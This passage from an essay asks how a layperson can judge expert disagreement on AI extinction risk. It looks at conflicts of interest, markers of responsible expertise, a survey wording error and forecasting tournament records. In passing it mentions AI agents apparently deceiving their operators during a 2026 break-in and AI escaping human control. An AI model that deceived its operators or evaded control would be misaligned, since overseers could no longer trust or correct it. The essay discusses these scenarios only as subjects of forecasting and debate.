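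Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believe, because he worked with them and several confirmed it in public, but he is a weaker witness to the danger itself. The science writer Philip Ball points out that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he cited the OpenAI hacking incident, which anyone could have read about. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This weakens his own case, so the pharmacist should believe it readily.

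Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He answered Coxon within hours in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

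The two parts of Hubinger's post deserve different discounts. The estimate could serve as marketing, because a product that might kill everyone must be powerful, and it also makes his own research look important. The remark about the missing plan is harder to explain as marketing, since a salesman would want customers to think the product powerful and under control. But speaking out probably did Hubinger little harm. Anthropic's founders had always talked openly about the danger, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Hubinger posted first and couldn't be sure of that reaction, so his remark about the plan still deserves more weight than an official warning.

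Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would gladly burn his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but he gave up nothing by saying so, whereas Coxon had given up his shares.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, but suggests that alarm can work as a kind of salesmanship even when it is sincere. He goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October. He thinks the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men who make technology no one else can understand, and has come to believe it. Resigning at a personal sacrifice doesn't refute this argument, because someone who believed the myth would resign too. Ball himself has little at stake beyond a columnist's wish for readers.

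If company culture produces the fear, as his theory holds, people outside the companies should be calmer. But academics in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues were about as worried as people in industry. Alexander cites the group's 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Academics may have absorbed the myth too, but then it isn't limited to people the companies pay.

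The Center for AI Safety organised the statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading (Constantin 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). The center objected that Anthropic warns about AI systems that build better AI systems but presents them to investors as a core advantage, and that it dropped its unilateral promises to pause.

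Some signatories were speaking in their own interest. Those who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Verdon and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's AI company xAI and now runs another, River AI. A competitor would be glad to sign whether or not Anthropic was careful, so such signatures are little evidence either way (a ratio near 1). The safety groups had more to lose, because they attacked a share sale that could enrich future donors to their cause. But they also gain standing by showing they are independent of the companies.

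None of this is evidence about extinction, because someone who thinks Anthropic's warnings are nonsense can still call the company a hypocrite. The signatories say Anthropic warns of a danger and races towards it anyway. Verdon, who wants faster progress, can agree with that, and so can Gary Marcus, who signed but rejects the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

In October Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He gave up little by doing so, since he is a professor and does not run one of them. LawZero, the nonprofit safety laboratory he founded in 2025, might even hire some of the people who leave. His call was also a recommendation, and the pharmacist already knew from his earlier warnings that he feared AI, so it should hardly change her estimate.

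### Why a charge that fits everyone settles nothing

If AI companies had told the public that there was no danger, rather than warning of it, cynics would have said that the companies wanted to avoid regulation. When self-interest would explain a warning and a reassurance equally well, noticing it doesn't help to show whether the danger is real. The same holds for nonprofits that need donors and sceptics who need investors.

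A well-founded charge of bias can show that a statement is weak evidence, but not that it is false, so it only returns the pharmacist to the estimate she had before hearing the statement. Sceptics often treat the fact that someone profits from a warning as a reason to think it false, and people who fear AI make the same mistake when they dismiss LeCun because of his company.

Surveys of AI researchers offer an example of how to use a charge of bias well. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, partly funded AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey. Scientific American reports that some researchers suspect this funding influenced the questions. The money comes from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and ranks AI among the gravest threats. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the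 counterarguments to AI risk, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

The pharmacist can't settle what Grace's funders intended, but she doesn't need to. The funding gives her a reason to examine the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, objected that some of them required people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Van Erven objected that the questions specified no mechanism for extinction. Anyone can check these objections against the questionnaire, regardless of who paid for it.

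Dietterich read the questions and declined to answer. Other sceptics could have done the same, despite the vague invitation. If many did, the results are skewed towards alarm even if the funder had no influence on them. Alexander's 2024 figures come from the same series of surveys, so people who distrust the questions won't accept his rebuttal of the corporate story either.

### Comparisons that would help

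Comparing groups avoids some of the difficulty that Levy raises, because it doesn't require judging any individual researcher's motives. The cancer-drug study that Goldman cites counted unfavourable conclusions by sponsor and found that their frequency differed greatly depending on who funded the research. This doesn't show which studies were right, since drug companies may mainly sponsor drugs they already expect to work.

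Comparing one person's views before and after their interests changed is better still. Alexander argues that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before there was an industry. If so, their fears can't have come from a wish to sell products, though that wish may help explain why they built the products.

LeCun passes a similar test. In Toronto in 2023, while working for Meta, he called the risk negligible, and he still had "zero concerns" in October 2026, after leaving. Meta's interests therefore don't explain his confidence, although his own start-up also gives him a reason to oppose strict rules.

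Hinton's case suggests that employment can also make people say less. He left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If that is common, public statements from inside the companies understate how worried people there are, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing. Internal messages that come out in lawsuits could show whether insiders are more or less worried than they say in public.

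Journalists could help by printing an expert's interests beside the quotation, as medical journals do for their authors. They could say what shares the expert holds and when he can sell them, who funds his laboratory, and whether he has signed an agreement not to criticise a former employer. Readers would still have to decide how much to discount what he says, but they could at least tell whether it goes against his interests.

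AI Impacts and its critics could each write a set of survey questions and send the two sets to random halves of the same list of researchers. The difference in the answers would show how much the wording matters. Someone could also collect a few hundred researchers' estimates of AI risk now and ask again whenever one of them changes employer. If estimates moved in the direction that suited the new employer, a layperson would know roughly how much to allow for an employer's influence. If they didn't change, she could give much less weight to where an expert works.

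## Whether an expert's conduct shows who deserves trust

An expert's motives are hard to see, but his responses to criticism are often public. Anderson thinks laypeople should look at those responses. She calls a scientist dogmatic if he ignores the objections of qualified critics, and arrogant if he still expects the public to take his word. She trusts neither kind, because nobody has reason to think their claims rest on a fair look at the evidence.

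### Anderson's markers of responsibility

Anderson lists four signs that a scientist is evading criticism.

1. He avoids peer review, for example by refusing to share data or methods, or by going to the press before making his case to other experts.
2. He keeps repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without replying to the refutation. Anderson calls this dialogic irrationality.
3. He promotes crackpot theories on other subjects.
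4. He chooses to associate with crackpots, for example by publishing their work.

She also treats faults such as cherry-picking data, quoting people out of context and persistently misrepresenting opponents as signs of dishonesty. In ranking expertise, she gives little weight to scientists who speak outside their own field.

Anderson illustrates the second sign with an argument about evolution. A denialist says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A paleontologist answers with a series of fossils from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denialist then repeats his claim. Even someone who knows nothing about fossils can see that he has not answered the paleontologist.

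If he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles and so could not be ancestors of whales, he would have been wrong, but the reply would have had the form of an answer. Anderson accepts that a layperson could not then have faulted him for dialogic irrationality. So this marker identifies only people who don't bother to reply.

Silence is also hard to interpret, and Anderson applies the marker only where the two sides have clearly engaged with each other. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published new evidence that he had detected gravitational waves. The sociologist Harry Collins asked many specialists about the paper and found that none of them had read it. Most of the field had rejected Weber's earlier claims about twenty years before and had stopped paying attention to his work.

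### What social knowledge can settle

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans argue that people without technical knowledge can still judge scientists, using a skill they call ubiquitous discrimination. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster 2013), a guide for the Australian Parliament, explains that everyone learns to size up neighbours, politicians and salespeople, and can use the same skill to decide which scientists "ought to be agreed with". For example, most people couldn't tell whether film of the moon landings was genuine, but they know how hard it would be to keep such a large hoax secret.

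People with closer experience can do better, an ability Collins and Evans call local discrimination. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, government scientists blamed it for radioactive contamination on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Sheep farmers there had for years heard misleading statements about the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. They doubted the scientists and suspected the plant, and according to Thomas and Buckmaster they were right. A journalist who has covered AI companies for ten years may have this kind of knowledge, but the pharmacist doesn't.

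*Transmuted Expertise* (2011), by Collins and Martin Weinel, uses its title as the name for social knowledge that people turn into technical judgements. This knowledge works best for deciding whether a scientific controversy exists at all. Collins told Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions* that "There never was a controversy" over the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Similarly, the co-discoverer of cold fusion, Martin Fleischmann, was a Fellow of the Royal Society and went on believing in it, but anyone who followed the news could tell that other scientists had given up on it.

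By this test the AI dispute is a real controversy, but the test can't tell the pharmacist which side will win.

Social judgement can also count good conduct against someone. British journalists shout "U-turn" at politicians who change position, but Anderson would call a scientist dogmatic for never changing position in the face of evidence. A review in American Scientist criticises Collins and Evans for paying little attention to how expertise works inside particular organisations. This gap matters for AI because outsiders seldom see how the leading companies treat staff who disagree.

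### Why good conduct should go with being right

Suppose two experts each start out wrong on 40% of yes-or-no questions, and critics can demonstrate half of all mistakes. One expert corrects every mistake that critics demonstrate, so she ends up right 80% of the time. The other never changes his mind and stays at 60%. If their errors are independent, she will be right in 73% of the cases where they disagree.

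If critics could demonstrate only a tenth of the mistakes, she would be right in just 54% of those cases. The debate over AI extinction is closer to this situation, because nobody can yet show that either side is wrong. Good conduct should therefore be better evidence for experts' claims about present systems than for their claims about the end of the century.

Careful people can also all make the same mistake. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasters who publish dated estimates and revise them. Everyone on its chart who revised an estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may all have responded sensibly to the same new systems, or they may have followed one another, and a layperson can't tell which from their good record-keeping.

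Good conduct is also easy to imitate, and Levy doubts that laypeople can tell reliable experts from "sophisticated mimics of expertise". Admitting a specific error is harder to fake than politeness, because the speaker has something to lose by it, but laypeople don't always reward it. The philosopher Stephen John, whom Levy cites, argues that people with a false picture of science can mistake ordinary scientific practice for fraud. According to *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, John also argues that sincerity, transparency and honesty are virtues in a person but not always in a scientific institution.

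### Questions a layperson can answer

The pharmacist can turn Anderson's markers, with a few additions, into questions that she can answer from public records.

| Question | Where to look | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Has the expert replied to the best-known objection? | Debates, replies in print | A bad reply still counts as a reply. |
| Does he share his data and reasoning? | Published reports, full survey questions | Company staff may not be free to share. |
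| Does he give numbers and dates? | Forecasts, interviews | A precise number may be a guess. |
| Does he say what would change his mind? | Essays, long interviews | Reporters may have cut it. |
| Would his opponents accept his description of their view? | Their replies | Opponents may be too touchy. |
| Does he record corrections and changes of view? | Dated notes, revised reports | Someone who publishes more has more to correct. |
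| Does he say when he is outside his field? | His publications | Nobody agrees which fields AI risk belongs to. |

A missing answer in one newspaper interview means little. A missing answer over several years of essays and talks means more.

### How the Forecasting Research Institute handled an error

On 10 November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released the first results from LEAP, its expert panel. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. That percentage isn't the probability of the scenario, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

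Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem. On the same forum, titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* showed how far apart the two numbers could be. To adapt titotal's example, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best answer to the institute's question is 36%, the average of those two shares weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. An expert with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 4% likely.

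The difference affects estimates of AI risk. In the institute's 2026 survey on catastrophe, the median expert gave it a 10% chance by 2100 if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If the pharmacist ignores intermediate rates of progress, she gets an overall risk of 3.8% when she takes rapid progress to be 23% likely, and 2.3% when she takes it to be 4% likely.

One of the report's writers agreed at once that the text should mention that "rapid" was only the best match among three scenarios, but defended calling the figure a probability. After more discussion with titotal, the institute conceded that point too. By 2 December it had changed the report's wording to "the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose 'rapid'" and corrected its public announcement.

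The institute also defended asking about the panel, because it wanted forecasts it could score later and people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that such a question separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what that person expects colleagues to say. Karger also thought the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings.

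titotal agreed that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report, which covered 18 questions, but was not persuaded by Karger's point about stubborn people. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is an even bet, or may think that the panel will vote at random. Nor could new wording repair the answers already given. The question ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted to having misread it, so nobody knows which question each person had in mind.

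The institute does well on the pharmacist's list. It had published the full question, which let an outsider catch the mistake. It answered its critics, changed the text and kept defending what it still believed. The critics behaved well too. titotal had the institute check the article for factual errors before publishing it, and Bouchard publicly thanked the institute for the change.

Bouchard also objected that even the slowest scenario assumed too much progress, and put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at "significantly less than 0.1%". The institute disagreed, replying that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard's estimate has a number and a date, so anyone will be able to check it.

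The institute's later summaries don't fully reflect the correction. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert gave 80%. The text describes that answer accurately, but the heading above it, "Most experts expect “AGI” before 2100", again leaves out the panel. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a post from February, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has its own reasons to object. The pharmacist should read the institute's full text before she relies on one of its headlines.

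### Matched cases from the two camps

Among the experts who are worried about AI, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project do well at giving numbers and dates and at reporting changes of view. Both appear in FutureSearch's chart of people who have published at least two forecasts, with ranges, of when AI will do most mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. They moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), their group commits to regular revisions and says the update was late partly because it took time to document changes to its forecasting model.

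Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, meet the same standard on the other side of the debate. Both are on the chart, and Besiroglu was an exception when most of the others moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. They are less good at describing their opponents' views, since Yudkowsky and Soares would hardly accept "unfalsifiable stories" as a summary of their case.

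In the Toronto debate, each camp had a speaker whose position was hard to test, which counts against both camps. Tegmark's claim that the risk was not zero would be true even if LeCun's tiny figure were correct, so almost nothing could show it to be wrong. Mitchell, on the sceptical side, never gave a figure for the risk. She may have thought that any figure would be falsely precise, but without one nobody can later check how good her judgement was.

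Of the three laureates, only Bengio is on FutureSearch's chart. FutureSearch says that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and seldom update the ones they make. Bengio's place on the chart gives the pharmacist a small reason to prefer his views on when powerful AI will arrive, but the chart doesn't cover the chance of catastrophe. Hinton could do better on her list by publicly explaining why the estimates attributed to him differ so much.

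### Whether any marker separates the camps

Anderson's test of peer review doesn't help laypeople choose between the two sides on AI risk, because both argue mainly in books, interviews and blog posts. Her test of dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a claim without answering its critics, doesn't help either, since prominent people on each side usually offer some kind of reply.

Willingness to give numbers and dates is the conduct that comes closest to separating the two sides. More of the people on FutureSearch's chart of forecasts fear an AI catastrophe than dismiss one. But FutureSearch chose whom to include, and admits that its shared definition is a stretch for some of them. People who expect powerful AI soon also have more reason to put a date on it, and a sceptic may withhold a number on principle because they share O'Donovan and colleagues' objection to such forecasts. The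 difference probably reflects the habits of two communities more than the honesty or care of their members.

These markers do distinguish between individuals within each camp. The pharmacist can use them to decide whom to read on each side, for instance Besiroglu rather than a sceptic who only mocks, and Kokotajlo rather than an alarmist who never gives a date. She would then compare the two positions as their more careful defenders present them.

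## Whether past forecasts show whom to trust on long-term risk

After picking out the careful writers in each camp, the pharmacist could ask which of them has been right before. Goldman thinks past accuracy may be the best evidence a layperson can get, but the pharmacist can't infer it from how often someone appears in the news. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, describes in Project Syndicate the sceptics' worry that the media pick experts who suit popular prejudice. If so, famous experts could be less accurate than obscure ones.

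### What makes a record usable

A forecast can be checked only if it gives a date and an outcome that both sides would recognise. Someone who says that AI will transform society can't be proved wrong, because no event would count against the prediction.

A record also needs enough forecasts to rule out luck. If a hundred commentators each guess at five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right, and the pharmacist is likely to hear about those three rather than the others.

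A layperson can learn little from even a long forecasting record unless she knows how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that 48% hit rate is good depends on how likely the events looked when each report came out. If each had looked only 20% likely, a well-informed reader would have expected about 14 hits, so 33 would be remarkable, but if each had looked 80% likely, 33 would be poor. A fair test therefore compares a forecaster with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the present trend will continue.

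### Levy's objection

Levy doubts that track records help in the disputes where people most need them. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing, so a mechanic who replaces good pads will still have a good track record.

In lasting controversies, the two sides also disagree about which forecasts came true. Levy's example is whether Covid lockdowns did more good than harm. Researchers haven't even settled how the 2008 recession affected mortality. By one estimate, it caused more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer, while other research finds that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions.

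The break-in at Hugging Face raises the same difficulty. If Hinton had forecast in 2025 that AI agents would soon deceive the people running them, he could have claimed a success in July 2026. LeCun would have answered that the agents only did as they were told.

Forecasters can avoid this by agreeing in advance on what will count. For example, few people dispute whether an AI system has reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. But nobody's view on extinction depends on that contest alone, and the questions that would settle the disagreement are much harder to define.

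Huang's *Track Records* describes a different problem, which arises even when records are perfect. In her computer model, scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, and everyone can see how well the others have predicted past tosses. When the scientists moved their estimates towards those of the best scorers, the group became less accurate, and the most respected scientists were a worse guide to the truth, because the group had settled too early on the opinions of a few people. The pharmacist doesn't cause this problem by consulting the records herself, but she should be wary if AI forecasters are all copying whoever did well last year.

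### The tournament of 2022

The most ambitious attempt to build usable track records on long-term risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report on the risks and benefits of research, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Finally, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

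The institute could not reward accurate forecasts about 2100 until that year, so it paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Extinction here included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

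Months of paid argument barely changed the participants' disagreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as probability theory requires. They argue that it is less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views once they had less reason to fear an embarrassing score. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This fits that explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

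Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. The pharmacist can conclude only that the two sides didn't persuade each other in written exchanges among near-strangers, not that they never could.

The experts' medians also may not represent the views of experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and this may have raised the experts' estimates. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

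Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak support for the sceptics, because the superforecasters predicted answers better mainly by predicting one another well. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they could know one another's views without those views being correct.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

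By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. Four of these questions concerned tests of AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that occurred.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
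| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, the pharmacist could multiply their ratios and find that together they favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they aren't independent, because all four depended on language models improving quickly, and someone who predicted that would probably have done well on all of them. If the four count as a single result, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

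The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. That makes it harder to credit the AI experts with special foresight, since they may simply have been enthusiastic about their own technology.

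Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between an average participant and one at the 57th percentile. Members of the educated public scored much lower, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

Individual participants did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. The no-change rule implies that AI will never kill everyone. That prediction will look right every year unless a catastrophe happens, so the rule's good score is no reason to trust it on extinction.

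The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. This is a reason to start from a survey median rather than from one impressive person, though it doesn't help in choosing between a survey of experts and a survey of superforecasters.

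The two groups have ranked differently in other contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 and again for 2023. Professional forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests both times, but AI experts underestimated it even more. Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey on AI progress during 2025, which the AI Digest ran partly to track whether the world was heading for rapid automation of AI research. Respondents predicted a score of 88% on a test of software repairs, and the best system reached 81%.

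### What the missing correlation means

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent difference between the groups' estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero.

The worried participants did not score worse than the sceptics, which counts against the popular view that people who fear AI are simply bad forecasters with vivid imaginations. The results also count against dismissing the sceptics' calm as general incompetence.

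Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, so this result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to judging long-term risk. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and estimates of risk would then show up as about 0.15, which is hard to tell from zero with 169 people. Several answers also depended on the same events, so the 38 questions provide less information than 38 independent ones would.

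The participants were also too alike. Most had already passed some test of skill or knowledge, so comparing them is like looking for a link between height and success among professional basketball players. Height matters a great deal, but someone who studied only professionals might miss it.

Good forecasters outside the tournament don't all side with the sceptics. One commenter on the announcement noted that two strong performers in Alexander's annual forecasting contest, the group Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted this was a tiny sample.

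### The records of individual commentators

Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known forecasting record on the worried side. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024 and finds 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Fully correct claims fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

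Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario looks impressive, and probably is, but nobody recorded at the time how likely each claim seemed. The grader also changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who is now Kokotajlo's colleague. Kokotajlo became widely known partly because the scenario did well, and readers seldom hear of people whose 2021 scenarios failed.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and others published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the team's own assessment, found that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the pace they had described. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on a software test by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast.

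Weighting the fifteen predictions equally gives a score of 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the team preferred to average by category, which lowered their score. They also admitted that one passage was too easy to deserve credit because it was already true when they wrote it.

Other readers graded the same scenario more generously. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in the autumn of 2025, calls its predictions for the middle of that year "substantially vindicated" and estimates that events were running about a month behind the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker*, by someone outside the team, gives each prediction its own page, with evidence on both sides and a note on what would change the verdict. The pharmacist would learn more from those pages than from a single percentage.

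In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests reading *AI 2027* as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. On that reading, Kokotajlo's team expected slower progress than the scenario describes. This makes the scenario hard to prove wrong, since its defenders can count fast progress as a success and say they expected slow progress, so Kokotajlo's dated median forecasts are a better test.

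Two more records leave room for argument about which forecasts were right. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Aschenbrenner had expected freely available models to decline, and they didn't. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, revisits ten qualitative forecasts made in January. She first judged one of them, that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, to be wrong, but then found the case less clear. A separate numerical forecast, of how long a software task AI could complete, already looked too cautious by early March.

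Nearly all these scores are about capabilities. *2025 in AI predictions* does include one commentator's forecast of harm, that an AI incident in 2025 would kill hundreds of people or cost billions, and rates it "Likely false". This one forecast is weak evidence about the worried camp as a whole, but forecasts of this sort are the ones the pharmacist most needs.

Sceptics are harder to score when they predict something won't happen. LeCun's claim to have "zero concerns" about extinction has no date. Marcus's denial that AI will kill everyone by 2030 does, but being right about it would barely distinguish him from his opponents. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 5%. If people are still here in 2031, Marcus will have been right about something his opponent thought 95% likely, so the pharmacist should move from 50% to about 51% in his favour.

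The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic about the pace of AI, publishes dated forecasts and grades them. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion of his latest grades, one reader accuses him of "rules lawyering" and another thinks he now looks like an optimist about self-driving cars. These anonymous comments are poor evidence of how well Brooks has done, but they support Levy's point that people can read the same forecast and disagree about whether it came true.

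### From capabilities to catastrophe

In Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), Scott Alexander half-jokingly suggests taking financial advice from economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, back when that was a fringe view. If there is a general skill of sorting good ideas from bad, it should carry over from one field to another.

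Nobody knows how far skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on the question.

The pharmacist can make more progress by splitting the risk into two parts. For an AI catastrophe to happen, very powerful AI must arrive, and it must then escape control or do enormous harm. An expert's good record of forecasting AI capabilities is direct evidence of their reliability on the first part, but hardly any evidence of their reliability on the second.

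A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement came from different expectations about the technology. The 78 superforecasters who answered had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When the organisers asked them to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, they said 1%. About two dozen AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The assumption reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates from about nine to one to six to one. When the question defined powerful AI by its effect on economic growth instead, the ratio fell to three to one. The sample of experts is small and the wording of the questions varied, but much of the disagreement remained in both versions.

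The experts' better forecasts on AI tests are therefore of limited use to the pharmacist. People with good records on the pace of AI can help her choose a figure between the median expert's 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, but those records don't show whether 10% is the right figure if progress is rapid.

Superforecasters are less calm about AI than they were in 2022, which matters to anyone who trusted them because of that calm. In its 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. Superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts expect.

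### What 2030 could add

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

If Bostrom says yes, a layperson who began with no preference between the experts and the superforecasters should become 90% confident that the experts are the better guide to AI progress. If he says no, she should favour the superforecasters, but with only 52% confidence, because both groups thought he was unlikely to say yes.

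The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast well over two or three years still do so over eight, which would begin to fill the gap that Muehlhauser found. Other questions cover employment, spending on computer research, nuclear weapons and public health emergencies. These would help a legislator decide whom to consult about the economy or the next pandemic. For AI risk, she would want forecasts of whether engineers can keep control of more capable systems. The institute has begun to bring opponents together to look for questions they would answer differently.

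## Predictions in AI risk arguments that a layperson can check

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time for the result to be useful. But an argument about a distant catastrophe usually includes claims about earlier events, and people can already begin to check some of them. If someone warned the pharmacist that a new drug would destroy patients' livers after twenty years, she would expect blood tests to show damage much sooner. Normal results would count against the warning, while abnormal ones would support it without proving it, because a mildly damaged liver often recovers.

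People who fear AI likewise expect weak systems to misbehave in small ways before a strong one does something nobody can undo. The pharmacist can't check that last step, but she can read what testers and companies publish about the earlier misbehavior. A result can help her choose between the two sides only if they expected different things, and it helps most if one side predicted it in writing.

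### What each side said would happen

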